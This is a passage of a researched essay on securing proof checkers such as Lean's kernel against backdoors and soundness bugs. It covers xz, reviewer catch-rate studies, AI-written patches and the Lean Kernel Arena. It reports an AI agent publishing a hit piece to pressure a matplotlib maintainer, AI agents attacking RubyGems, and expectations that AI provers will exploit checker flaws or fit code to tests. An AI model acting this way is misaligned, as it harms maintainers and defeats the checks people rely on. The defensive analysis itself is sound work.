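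Patch review neither stopped the attack nor revealed it. Collin reviewed Jia Tan's early patches, which were harmless, but by the time the harmful ones arrived, Jia Tan could merge them directly. Closer scrutiny of newcomers would have come too early to catch the backdoor. This is a strong argument against exempting established members from the rules on soundness-critical code, as Rust does. If every such change had needed a second person's approval, Jia Tan would at least have had to deceive a reviewer to merge the harmful patches. However, the typo in the Landlock test suggests that Collin might have approved some of them.

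The clean-up took two months. Collin found malicious files in eight commits, reviewed the rest of the work and published clean releases on 29 May.

### Would a verifier be an easier target?

Lean's official kernel has more people working on it than xz did. A dedicated organisation, the Lean FRO, develops it, and at least two experts handled the Collatz repair. Still, there are few people to call on. Breitner, who reviewed that repair, was officially on leave at the time.

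Some of the external checkers look more like xz, since nanoda and lean4lean are each largely one person's work. Con-leche also began as one person's project. Breitner started the experiments that led to it at the end of July, while on leave, and in November Lean users turned to it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner is well known and con-leche comes with its own proof, but a tired author of another such tool might welcome a stranger's help.

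The xz backdoor could have let the attackers run commands on a large number of servers. Getting Lean to accept a false theorem currently has no comparable use for a thief, but it will become more valuable as companies use proofs to decide which software to run. GasStationManager argued that in a world with AI smarter than people, the proof checker could become the most high-stakes software humanity has. Lean users already have money at stake, since AI companies use whether Lean accepts a proof as a signal for training models.

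An attacker might also ignore soundness and put an ordinary backdoor in a verifier. Lean can run code from the files it processes, and AI companies run Lean on their own machines, so a compromised copy could steal secrets. Such an attack would closely resemble xz and require no knowledge of logic. A soundness flaw takes more work to exploit, because the attacker must also get somebody to accept a proof that uses it. That used to be a serious obstacle, but it is a smaller one now that people accept proofs millions of lines long from AI systems they do not trust.

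The biggest difference is in how someone would notice the flaw. The xz backdoor ran extra code whenever someone tried to log in, which took measurable time. A missing check in a proof checker's kernel adds no running time and, if anything, makes the kernel slightly faster. It causes no crashes, and a proof that wasn't written to exploit the gap may never reach it. The first visible symptom could be that the kernel accepts a false theorem, which people would notice only if they doubted the theorem.

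*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between the two specialists who wrote it, called Max and Thomas in the text, about how long a flawed AI-generated Lean proof could go undetected. Max wins if, within a year of September 2026, such a proof passes `comparator`, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and the flaw still takes 48 hours or more to discover. The flaw could be a misleading theorem statement or a bug in Lean.

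Thomas and Max both expect AI systems to cheat. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, thinks the community would catch it quickly, because a fake that gets past one part of Lean tends to fail in another. For example, the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof fails in Lean's front end and produces an error when a user tries to inspect it in the editor. Max, who has worked in security, expects at least one exploit to be subtle enough to get through.

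Thomas's argument seems convincing for famous results. Everyone knew that a short disproof of Collatz was suspicious, and experts were eager to find the flaw. But a saboteur who knew of a secret flaw would do better to use it in an obscure lemma, such as one about a firewall, in a library that nobody discusses. Thomas also worries about a small exploit hidden in a very large package, since a model can now write 100 million lines of Lean. His tests would still work in such cases, but somebody would have to run them routinely, not only when a proof looked suspicious.

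### What agents change

Jia Tan did about 14 months of useful work before gaining the right to merge changes, while at least two other identities put pressure on the maintainer. With coding agents, the useful work takes much less effort. One person could run dozens of contributors, each with a plausible history, and have them contribute to every small project in a verifier's trusted computing base. The same agents could also write complaints while posing as impatient users.

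An AI agent has already put public pressure on a maintainer. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun offered a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request because an AI had plainly written it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Willison (2026) recounts the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and quotes Shambaugh's description of it as an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper".

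The attempt failed, and it is only one case. The agent was clumsy, since a public attack makes maintainers wary. Kumar and Ens got further with ordinary complaints, which a language model could easily imitate. Maintainers would probably not recognise a well-run campaign of that kind, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that none exist.

If maintainers know that a machine can produce a year of tidy contributions, they may also see less reason to grant merge rights for such a record. They may ask for a video call, a known employer or a personal introduction instead. That would hinder an attacker like Jia Tan, but it would also shut out honest volunteers who prefer to stay anonymous, including some of the people who find kernel bugs.

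Attackers don't need to earn trust if they can steal the access of someone who has it. Willison points out that they could get in through anyone with publishing rights to any package a program depends on. He also pointed to a September 2026 report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby language. Agents that work for a project add to the problem because they also need credentials that somebody could steal, such as the access token used by Z3's automated jobs.

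Cox wants GitHub to restrict a setting that can let a stranger's pull request trigger jobs with the project's privileges. Attacks through it are so common that they have a nickname, "pwn requests". A verifier project can turn that setting off today and stop any agent that reads strangers' issues from changing code, without having to judge whether a contributor is honest.

Willison's preferred defence for users is to wait a few days before installing a new release, in the hope that someone else spots an attack first. A wait that short would not have helped with xz, because 33 days passed between the first bad release and Freund's report. Waiting is also a poor fit for verifiers because it delays soundness fixes. The fake Collatz proof got past a copy of nanoda that was a week out of date, and Lean's developers responded by tracking new versions of nanoda daily, according to de Moura. If users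 installed soundness fixes immediately and waited only for other releases, an attacker could call a bad release a fix. Jia Tan's second backdoored version did contain real bug fixes. An exception for urgent repairs is therefore safe only if someone other than the author has read the change and confirmed what it does.

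## How often do human and AI reviewers catch a bad patch?

Requiring someone other than the author to review each change helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. Researchers have measured how often reviewers notice flaws, mostly with web code and volunteer reviewers. Even people who know they are looking for security flaws miss many of them.

### Experiments with planted flaws

For an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application for security flaws. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and no developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more real flaws partly because they were quicker to report anything suspicious.

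Some flaws are much harder to see than others, even when they have the same cause. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The code did not check a value the user typed in. In one version, the value went straight into a database query, a well-known flaw called SQL injection, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65 percent) found it. In the other version, employees could buy a negative number of days off and receive money for them, and 14 of 66 reviewers (21 percent) noticed.

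The researchers then said that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the negative number, but 60 still missed the flaw. Some of them had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

The negative number is the more relevant case for proof kernels. The flaw is a missing check, as in the Collatz bug, and no textbook pattern alerts the reviewer to it.

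Many reviewers do not look for security problems unless asked. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed developers about what they focus on during review, only 9 mentioned security, although 105 worked on security-sensitive software. Once asked about security, 111 said they always considered it.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested how much it helps to ask reviewers to look for security flaws. They planted two flaws in 160 lines of Java for registering users. The code wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers have long known how to defeat. The team divided 150 reviewers into four groups.

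| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A short instruction roughly tripled the share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw. The paper's figure of "eight times more likely" is a ratio of odds. Adding a checklist, even the short one, brought no significant further gain, though with about 40 people in a group the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The only uninstructed reviewer who found the password in the log worked at a bank that sends staff warnings about this mistake.

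These figures may overstate how well reviewers perform in general. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 357 quit before the end, and those who finished were probably more motivated than average. But they were reading unfamiliar code for a five-dollar donation to charity, and a maintainer has better reasons to concentrate.

### The "hypocrite commits" sent to Linux

Reviewers who do not know they are in an experiment should behave more naturally. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent four small patches to Linux under false names. Each was meant to fix a minor bug but also introduce a vulnerability. Wu and Lu (2020) explained in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* that they planned to reveal the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, before it could reach users.

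Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, describes how reviewers handled the four patches in *Trust and the Linux kernel* (2025). One maintainer instantly rejected a patch that repeated an earlier attempt at the same fix. Maintainers recognised that two others were wrong and offered possible solutions. The sender ignored one reply and apologised after the other. The fourth patch was accepted, but it was harmless. Its author had misunderstood the code and accidentally written a valid patch, which the researchers' paper counted as flawed.

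The reviewers therefore caught all three patches that were actually harmful. One of Kroah-Hartman's slides reads "Our development model works!", followed by "We got lucky". Three patches are too few to tell which is right. A reviewer with only a 37 percent chance of catching each one would still catch all three about one time in 20.

The main ethical objection was that the maintainers had not agreed to take part. Wu and Lu replied that they were studying a process and not people, but conceded that the experiment had wasted maintainers' time. The university's ethics board exempted the work, but only after the experiment. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of the researchers who had complained to the conference argued that wasting people's time without their consent is itself a harm. Another reader compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that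 companies routinely send their staff. The comparison is weak because, as somebody answered, a senior person authorises those tests and employees have usually accepted the terms.

In April 2021 five more poor patches arrived from the University of Minnesota. Kroah-Hartman suspected that the experiment was continuing and announced a ban on all the university's contributions. The computer science department apologised in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) for the "hypocrite commits" but said it had sent the April patches in good faith. By then the researchers had withdrawn their paper, hours before the publisher was going to revoke it.

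The ban also led to an audit, which is more informative about review than the experiment was. By Kroah-Hartman's count, 95 developers helped to re-examine 435 commits from the university that Linux had already accepted. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results:

- 349 commits were correct.
- 39 were wrong and still needed fixing.
- 25 had been wrong, but later commits had already fixed them.
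- 22 fell outside these groups, mostly because they no longer mattered or came from before the research group existed.

That makes 64 faulty commits, or about 15 percent. Kroah-Hartman's slides give a figure of roughly 20 percent, which appears to count all 22 of the others as incorrect.

The maintainers stopped three deliberately harmful patches but had let through 64 honest mistakes, 39 of which stayed in Linux until the audit. Nearly all the university's patches changed error-handling code that seldom runs, in obscure drivers that few people know well. The audit does not give a catch rate, because nobody counted the faulty patches that reviewers rejected over the same years.

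Kroah-Hartman called the university's patches very poor, but given Linux's overall record, I doubt they were unusual. In 2021, 17 percent of all Linux commits were labeled as fixes for an earlier commit. The two percentages measure different things, but both suggest that errors routinely get past review in one of the world's most closely watched projects.

### What happens to patches from coding agents

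Most of the data on AI-written patches comes from AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five coding agents (*AIDev*, 2026). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) puts the total at 932,791. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects, each starred by at least 100 users.

Acceptance rates from this collection depend heavily on which pull requests the researchers count. For Copilot, the agent that works on Z3, *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports 45 percent. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68 percent, counting only closed pull requests that someone other than their creator had commented on or reviewed, in projects with certain licences. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers pull requests with human comments in projects with at least 500 stars,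 and its figures work out to 59 percent.

Merge rates for Claude Code also vary. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that maintainers merged 84 percent of 567 pull requests made with it, just over half of those without further changes. In Peralta and colleagues' data, the rate was 61 percent. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those the same people wrote themselves in the same projects.

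Agents do better with documentation and build files than with functional code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers rejected 46 percent of 3,225 bug fixes by four agents. Verifier projects should probably expect results closer to those for bug fixes.

Pull requests are sometimes rejected for reasons other than bad code. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear technical failure, such as a failing test, in only 36 percent. Another 31 percent were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible explanation.

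Acceptance is even harder to interpret. The team read 364 merged pull requests and, in 79 percent of them, found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or changed the code. For Codex, it was 165 out of 167. Some reviewers may have read the code closely and found nothing to correct, while others may have approved it after a glance. Peralta and colleagues had no data on review times, which might have helped to distinguish the two.

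METR (2026) estimates that maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the AI-written patches that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real bug reports. It asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without telling them who or what had written the code. The maintainers sometimes objected to the style, but they also found patches that did not solve the reported problem or broke other code.

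To check the maintainers' consistency, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the same projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, and METR's estimate of one half accounts for this. Much of the disagreement was over finishing touches, since the maintainers thought about 85 percent of the human patches were at least four-fifths of the way to being ready. Still, whether a patch is accepted evidently depends a good deal on who reviews it.

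The agents in the experiment were at a disadvantage because they could not respond to criticism as a human contributor would. The newest of the five models also dates from 2025, so today's models would probably do better. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict and reject valid patches, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. METR checked for this and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch in 1 of 27 cases.

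### Two harmful patches in a thousand

Reviewers also raise false alarms, which matter more when harmful patches are rare. Suppose a project receives 1,000 patches, 2 of them harmful, and a hypothetical reviewer catches 70 percent of the harmful patches and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones.

1. The reviewer catches 2 × 0.70 = 1.4 harmful patches on average.
2. The reviewer also flags 998 × 0.05 = 49.9 harmless ones.
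3. That makes about 51 alarms, of which 1.4, or fewer than 3 percent, are real.

Somebody has to investigate about 37 alarms for each real one, and may well stop looking carefully after the first few dozen false alarms.

A second reviewer can either catch more harmful patches or reduce false alarms, depending on how the project combines the two opinions. The table assumes that both reviewers have the same detection and false-alarm rates and make mistakes independently.

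| Rule | Harmful patches stopped, out of 2 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1.40 | 50 |
| Two reviewers, and either can block | 1.82 | 97 |
| Two reviewers, and both must object | 0.98 | 2.5 |

If a project requires two approvals, either reviewer can block a patch. This cuts the share of harmful patches that get through from 30 percent to 9 percent, but nearly doubles the false alarms. Having a second reviewer confirm each alarm instead removes almost all the false alarms, but also nearly a third of the real ones.

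Reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a flaw that one reviewer misses is often hard for everyone to spot. Suppose every reviewer always catches the same half of the harmful patches and has a 40 percent chance of catching each of the other, harder ones. Each reviewer still catches 70 percent on average, but two reviewers both miss a hard patch 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of the time. As a result, 18 percent of all harmful patches get through, twice the figure in the table.

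The experiment with the holiday code shows how many reviewers a hard flaw can require. At the rates Braz and colleagues measured before the warning, three reviewers working separately would have a better than 90 percent chance of finding the SQL injection, but it would take ten to have that chance of finding the negative-number flaw.

Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same explanation of the patch, or on each other. One participant in the 2022 experiment missed the MD5 flaw and wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment". A second approval adds little if each reviewer assumes the other read the patch carefully.

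### AI reviewers

AI systems now review patches as well as write them. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, bots review pull requests from agents more often than those from humans. Peralta and colleagues began with 11,048 pull requests by agents and removed 1,249 on which no human had commented. By their totals, projects had merged 595 of those. A person may still have approved the merge, but any written review came from bots. Fedora's rule that AI may not be the sole judge of a contribution addresses this.

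To judge an AI reviewer, a project needs both its catch rate and its false alarm rate. A bot that flags every patch will catch every flaw, but it is useless because it can't distinguish bad patches from good ones. A list of bugs that a model has found doesn't provide either rate.

The AI searches of Lean's kernel at least show that models can find flaws that experts have missed, though they also miss some themselves, as Stérin's search did with the Collatz bug. Those searches focused on finding bugs in existing code. A model that reads a new patch once, among dozens of others, may do worse, or it might do better because the patch narrows down where to look.

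The risk of shared mistakes is especially high when the same model writes and reviews a patch. Copilot handled division by zero correctly in its `mod` rules for Z3, but if it had missed that case when writing the patch, it might well have missed it again when reviewing it. Starting a fresh session removes any bias from the earlier reasoning but doesn't change the model's training. If that training has also led the model to favour its own style of code, it will be lenient on its own patches, which are the ones that most need a second opinion. A different company's model is a better choice, although it may still miss the same errors if it was trained on much of the same public code.

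Proof checkers have an advantage over most software because an AI reviewer can often show that its alarm is real. If it claims that a patch makes the kernel unsound, it can try to construct a proof of False that the patched kernel accepts, and the maintainer only has to run it. For an SMT solver, it can look for a formula that the patched version gets demonstrably wrong. If the reviewer had to back each alarm with such a demonstration, most of the 50 false alarms in the example would take up some computing time and very little human attention.

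A project should use such demonstrations to decide which warnings are urgent, but it should not dismiss warnings that lack one, because a model may be right about a missing check and unable to exploit it. Lean's developers acted on Adjedj's warning during the Collatz repair without waiting for a proof of False.

### What carries over to proof kernels

None of these experiments tested people on a proof kernel. Kernels differ from web applications in important ways, including that they receive fewer patches. Lean 4.33.0, which followed an intensive bug hunt, had twelve kernel changes. At the false alarm rate in the example, a reviewer would wrongly flag fewer than one of them on average. Even a reviewer who wrongly flagged half of them would create only six investigations. A kernel project can therefore use human or AI reviewers who are far more suspicious than would be practical on a busy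 web project, and can let any one of them block a patch.

Kernel reviewers are also specialists, which probably helps. Before the 2022 experiment, two security engineers tried the task with the longer checklist and found both planted flaws. Kernel reviewers presumably have soundness in mind already, so they are more like the instructed groups than the uninstructed one. But that means they already have most of the benefit of instruction, and more than half of the instructed reviewers still missed the password in the log.

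Expertise also tends to be uneven within a project. Linux's maintainers are experts, but most of the Minnesota group's changes were in parts of the code that get little attention. Lean's code for nested types also got little attention before 2026. For a patch to such code, the number of approvals matters less than whether any approver understands that part of the kernel.

A project could test its own reviewers on old bugs. It could take the changes listed as causes of Rocq's past flaws, mix them with harmless ones and ask reviewers to pick out the bad ones. But the best reviewers may remember the bugs, and AI models have probably seen the list in training, so both would appear better than they are.

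New planted flaws would avoid that problem. Linux now allows research on its developers' behaviour only if they opt in. A proof checker's kernel team could opt in to occasional unannounced tests, with one trusted person making sure that no planted flaw reaches a release. The team would need roughly 30 patches with planted flaws to distinguish a catch rate of 70 percent from one of 90 percent. That is more than twice the number of real kernel changes in Lean 4.33.0, and each would take time from the few people who can review the real ones.

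## How much protection do several independent checkers give?

If reviewers miss a flaw in a kernel patch, another checker may still reject the false proofs that the patched kernel accepts, but only if it does not have the same flaw. Lean users now have dozens of external checkers, but AI systems wrote some of them and others share code, so it is unclear how much protection each one adds.

### How a second program rechecks a proof

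Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, explains the procedure in the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*. A program called an exporter writes the theorem, its proof and everything they depend on to a text file in the kernel's simple language. The external checker then checks the file's contents.

1. It reads the file into a list of declarations, which are the axioms, definitions, theorems and types.
2. For each declaration, it makes sure that the name is new and that the statement is well formed.
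3. For a theorem, it works out what the proof actually proves and compares the result with the statement.
4. For an inductive type, it checks the definition and the rules for computing with it.
5. It prints whichever statements the user asks to see.

Nobody has to trust the exporter, because the checker rejects a garbled proof and the user can see in the printed statement if one theorem has been swapped for another. However, the guide warns that a basic checker does not stop an author from misleading the reader, for example by changing a definition deep in the file, where nobody will look, or by using look-alike characters.

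Exporting also defeats tricks that depend on running code in the same process as the kernel. It does not help with flaws like the Collatz bug, where the kernel itself accepts a bad declaration, because the exporter copies that declaration into the file.

### Comparator and `lake check`

Lean's developers built Comparator to judge AI-written proofs in a series of mathematics competitions. The user states the theorem in a file called Challenge and leaves the proof blank. The other party supplies a file called Solution with the same theorem and a proof. Lean's *Comparator* page describes the next steps.

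1. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports them.
2. It checks that every definition behind the theorem's statement is the same in both.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the user has permitted.
4. It runs everything in Solution through Lean's kernel, and through nanoda as well if the user has switched that on.

The second step prevents the trick with altered definitions, as long as the user controls Challenge and everything it imports. The user also must not have compiled Solution beforehand, because code in it could have changed Challenge. The sandbox must contain the code it runs, and the recommended command includes an extra restriction because the sandboxing tool had a known vulnerability that Linux 7.1 was due to fix. Finally, the kernel must be correct. With nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct, but when the fake Collatz proof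 appeared, neither was correct for users whose version of nanoda was a week old.

Comparator can't check whether an answer is interesting. Suppose Challenge requires a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and whoever wrote it hopes to get "true" or "false". A solver can give the Riemann hypothesis itself as the answer and prove the equivalence in one step. The developers therefore require a further check, possibly by a person, whenever Challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in.

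Lean 4.35, released in October 2026, added `lake check`, a simpler command for rechecking a project. According to de Moura, it exports the project and runs it through `leanchecker`, the official kernel without the rest of Lean. Both steps happen in a sandbox, which users can turn off only with the option `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`. The strictest mode, `lake check --paranoid`, also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron.

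In that mode Lean runs the official kernel a second time with a hardened memory allocator. An allocator gives a program blocks of memory. A program that writes past the end of its block, as Lean's runtime did in the bug that Gopinathan found, may damage other data and continue with wrong values. The hardened allocator is meant to stop the program instead. It doesn't help if the kernel is missing a check, because the kernel's logic is unchanged.

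Lean's manual still recommends Comparator for possibly malicious proofs, while `lake check` is better suited to people who want to recheck their own work. De Moura asks these users to report any proof on which the kernels disagree. Not every disagreement will be a soundness bug, because a checker can also reject a valid proof. In late November's results from the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for checkers, lean4lean wrongly rejected seven of 150 valid tests.

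### The Lean Kernel Arena

Joachim Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026. On 25 February he counted five checkers (Breitner 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*): the official kernel, lean4lean, nanoda, an unfinished one in Python and a deliberately simple one of his own. By late November the Arena's table had 36 rows, including checkers written in COBOL, Fortran, TeX and assembly language. Some rows are variants of the same program, so there are fewer than 36 separate checkers.

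Lean Kernel Arena's tests are exported files. Checkers must reject 97 invalid proofs and accept 150 valid ones. The other 30 tests are corner cases that a checker may reasonably accept or reject, so the arena does not score them. A checker can also decline a test, and a crash or timeout counts as declining.

The ranking sorts checkers first by soundness, measured by how many invalid proofs they accepted, and then by how many valid proofs they rejected. It then compares the time they need for Mathlib, placing any checker that cannot finish Mathlib below those that can, and finally the number of tests they declined. The Python checker, rpylean, is in 33rd place because it accepted four invalid proofs, even though it checks Mathlib in about 96 seconds of calculated processor time, against nearly 34 minutes for the official kernel.

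By February, writing the tests had already exposed faults in both nanoda and lean4lean. One test concerns the rules for computing with natural numbers. The export file contains these rules, and a checker should derive its own copy from the definition and compare the two. If it mistakenly compares the file's rules with themselves, it will accept any rules, including ones that lead to a proof of False. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* records that nanoda accepted such a proof before its fix. A newer Rust checker called kiota derives some of these details itself instead of trusting the file. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* shows that kiota rejected 95 of the invalid proofs, declined two and accepted none.

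Breitner also raised a problem that the tests cannot solve, the lack of a clear specification for external checkers. In practice, their developers mostly copy what the official kernel does. When nanoda accepted a kind of declaration that the official kernel rejects, Breitner kept the test even though the difference could not lead to a proof of False, because he had little to judge by except the official kernel's behaviour. Bailey then added the check. Copying the official kernel makes the checkers compatible, but they may also copy its mistakes.

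### A checker written entirely by Claude Code

Paulo Matos developed Vow, a new programming language for AI agents to write in. To test it, an agent wrote a complete Lean kernel in Vow, entirely through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the program confidently, but the late November results match only part of the description.

| Description | Result |
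|---|---|
| "Sound-by-construction on what it accepts" | Accepted 2 of 97 invalid proofs, rejected 84 and declined 11 |
| Declines what it does not support, rather than falsely rejecting it | Rejected 1 of 150 valid proofs, accepted 116 and declined 33 |
| Accepts the full tutorial suite | Gave the expected answer on all 141 tutorial tests |
| Accepts all 54,475 declarations of Lean's core library, Init | Ran out of time on Init |

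The timeout does not disprove the last claim, since the checker might finish with a longer limit. The two accepted proofs are a more serious problem. Judging by the names of the tests, one involves the computation rules for a nested inductive type, and the other is a definition that uses a universe variable it never declared. Perhaps neither gives a proof of False in this checker, but a program that was sound by construction should have rejected both. The word "construction" suggests that somebody had a reason to expect soundness from the design, but the entry does not include one.

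Both mistakes were outside the tutorial, which takes developers through Lean's rules one small test at a time. Breitner designed it so that someone writing a new checker could keep working until the next test passed. Coding agents are very good at this, so a perfect tutorial score mainly shows that the agent finished the exercise. The same would be true of the rest of the suite if an agent worked until every test passed, and anyone can download most of the tests.

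A single wrongly accepted proof shows that a checker is faulty, but a checker can pass any number of tests and still be unsound. Even if the 97 invalid proofs were a random sample of all those somebody might submit, a checker that rejected all 97 could still accept up to about 3 percent of the rest, at 95 percent confidence. The sample is far from random, because many of the tests come from known bugs. Carneiro (2024) argues in *Lean4Lean* that testing works best on frequent, minor errors. Soundness bugs tend to be in places nobody tested, because the developer never thought of the error.

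A test suite is more useful for checking patches. If a kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs before a change and accepts one afterwards, the maintainers have found a serious problem in a few minutes. For AI-written patches, they could keep some tests private so that the agent cannot adjust its code to fit them. Either way, a passing result shows that the patch has not brought back a known bug, but it is weak evidence that the patch has not added a new one.

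### Has an external checker ever caught a kernel bug?

Paulson knew of no kernel bug that an external checker had caught. De Moura has offered an example, a 2022 arithmetic bug in Lean that he says the external checker nanoda caught. The public evidence does not settle what happened, and the dates are hard to reconcile with his account.

The case cannot come from Lean 3, the previous version. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel in its entire release history, and fast arithmetic with large numbers was one of the features that Lean 4 added. But the old external checkers did not work with Lean 4. Only in January 2024 did *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)* (Bailey, 2024) announce that nanoda, a checker written in Rust, was up to date with Lean 4. Two months later, Carneiro's paper still listed it as forthcoming.

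One arithmetic bug is well documented, but it dates from 2021, and a user found it rather than an external checker. On 31 January of that year, Himmel (2021) posted a short proof of False in *Contradiction?*. The problem was the remainder after division by zero, the special case that Copilot later had to handle in Z3. Lean's definition gives `n % 0 = n`, but the C code that the kernel used for speed returned 0. Lean could therefore prove that 1 % 0 was both 1 and 0, and so that 1 equals 0. Carneiro pointed to the faulty line seven minutes after Himmel's post, and de Moura pushed a fix the same day.

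De Moura may have meant a different bug, or somebody may have run an old false proof through nanoda after 2024 and seen it fail. A later rejection would show that nanoda lacks the bug, but not that anyone discovered the bug through nanoda. Without a dated record of the rejection, the 2022 case does not refute Paulson's claim. Rocq's coqchk, which exposed missing universe constraints in 2014, is the better counterexample.

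External checkers also had few chances to catch anything. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large mathematical collaboration, rechecked its results with lean4lean and believed it was the first project to do so. It also used `lean4checker`, which reruns proofs through the official kernel and so cannot detect a flaw in that kernel. Mathlib's maintainers wanted to run nanoda automatically as early as January 2024, but Bailey did not report a job that checks each tagged version until June 2025. The proofs being checked were also all written in good faith, and such proofs rarely trigger obscure bugs.

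Paulson judges a checker by whether it has revealed a previously unknown bug, but users who accept proofs from AI systems are concerned with whether it would have blocked a false proof. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all six kernel bugs from Selsam's AI search, so anyone already running nanoda would have been protected before the search found them.

### When checkers fail together

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in 1,000. If their failures are independent, they both accept the same invalid proof 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or once in a million. If the failures are related, the calculation needs another term:

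P(both fail) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the failure rate of each checker and r is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0 means the failures are unrelated, and 1 means the checkers always fail on the same proofs. With r = 0.1, the result is 0.000001 + 0.0000999, or about once in 10,000.

| Correlation | Both checkers fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 91,000 |
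| 0.1 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

A second checker is still worth having at a correlation of 0.1, since it prevents about nine out of ten failures. But the benefit is a hundred times smaller than it would be if the checkers failed independently. Making the second checker perfect on easy cases would not change this much, because the benefit depends on how it does on the cases the first gets wrong.

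John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and found that most were highly reliable. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than if they had failed independently, and sometimes as many as eight did. Some of the students had made the same mistake. In other cases, different mistakes caused failures on the same inputs because some parts of the problem were harder to get right.

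The Arena shows a similar pattern. Its late November table has 29 wrong acceptances of invalid proofs across all 36 rows. Six of these, each in a different row, are for the same proof about nested inductive types, which the Vow checker also wrongly accepted. If the 29 were spread at random over the 97 tests, almost every test would have none or one. Two of the six rows are variants of one program, but code that looks unrelated still failed on the same difficult feature.

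The Fortran checker also made the Vow checker's other mistake. It accepted six invalid proofs, including both that the Vow checker accepted. If the two programs failed independently, the chance of this overlap would be about one in 300. The correlation between their failures on these tests is 0.57, which is probably too high for ordinary use because the tests concentrate on difficult features and this pair was singled out after the results were known. The overlap still shows that writing a checker in another language does not make its failures independent.

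This arithmetic applies only to failures that occur by chance, whereas an attacker searches for a single proof that fools every checker. The Lean Language Reference warns that one proof can exploit a different bug in each checker, as the fake Collatz proof did, so two checkers with no bugs in common can still both accept it. Each additional checker mainly raises the number of bugs the attacker must find and combine. Old versions are especially weak against attackers because their bugs are public.

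### Which checkers count as independent?

The kernels in `lake check --paranoid` differ less than their number suggests.

| Kernel | Origin of the code | Uses Lean's own runtime for arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, in two builds | Lean's developers, in C++ | Yes |
| lean4lean | Carneiro, in Lean, closely following the official kernel | Yes |
| con-leche | Claude, under Breitner's supervision, in Lean | Yes |
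| con-ron | An AI translation of con-leche into Rust | No |
| nanoda | Bailey, in Rust | No |

A fault in Lean's runtime like the one Himmel found could make the official kernel, lean4lean and con-leche all give wrong results, so agreement among them would give little protection against it. A mistake in the checking algorithm would affect different groups of checkers. Con-leche and con-ron deliberately use the same algorithm, because de Moura wants the pair to expose faults in Lean's compiler and runtime. Lean4lean has already shared the Collatz bug with the official kernel through ported code. Nanoda differs from the official kernel in both runtime and algorithm, so it is the most valuable of the four additions for catching errors that nobody anticipated, even though it has had bugs of its own.

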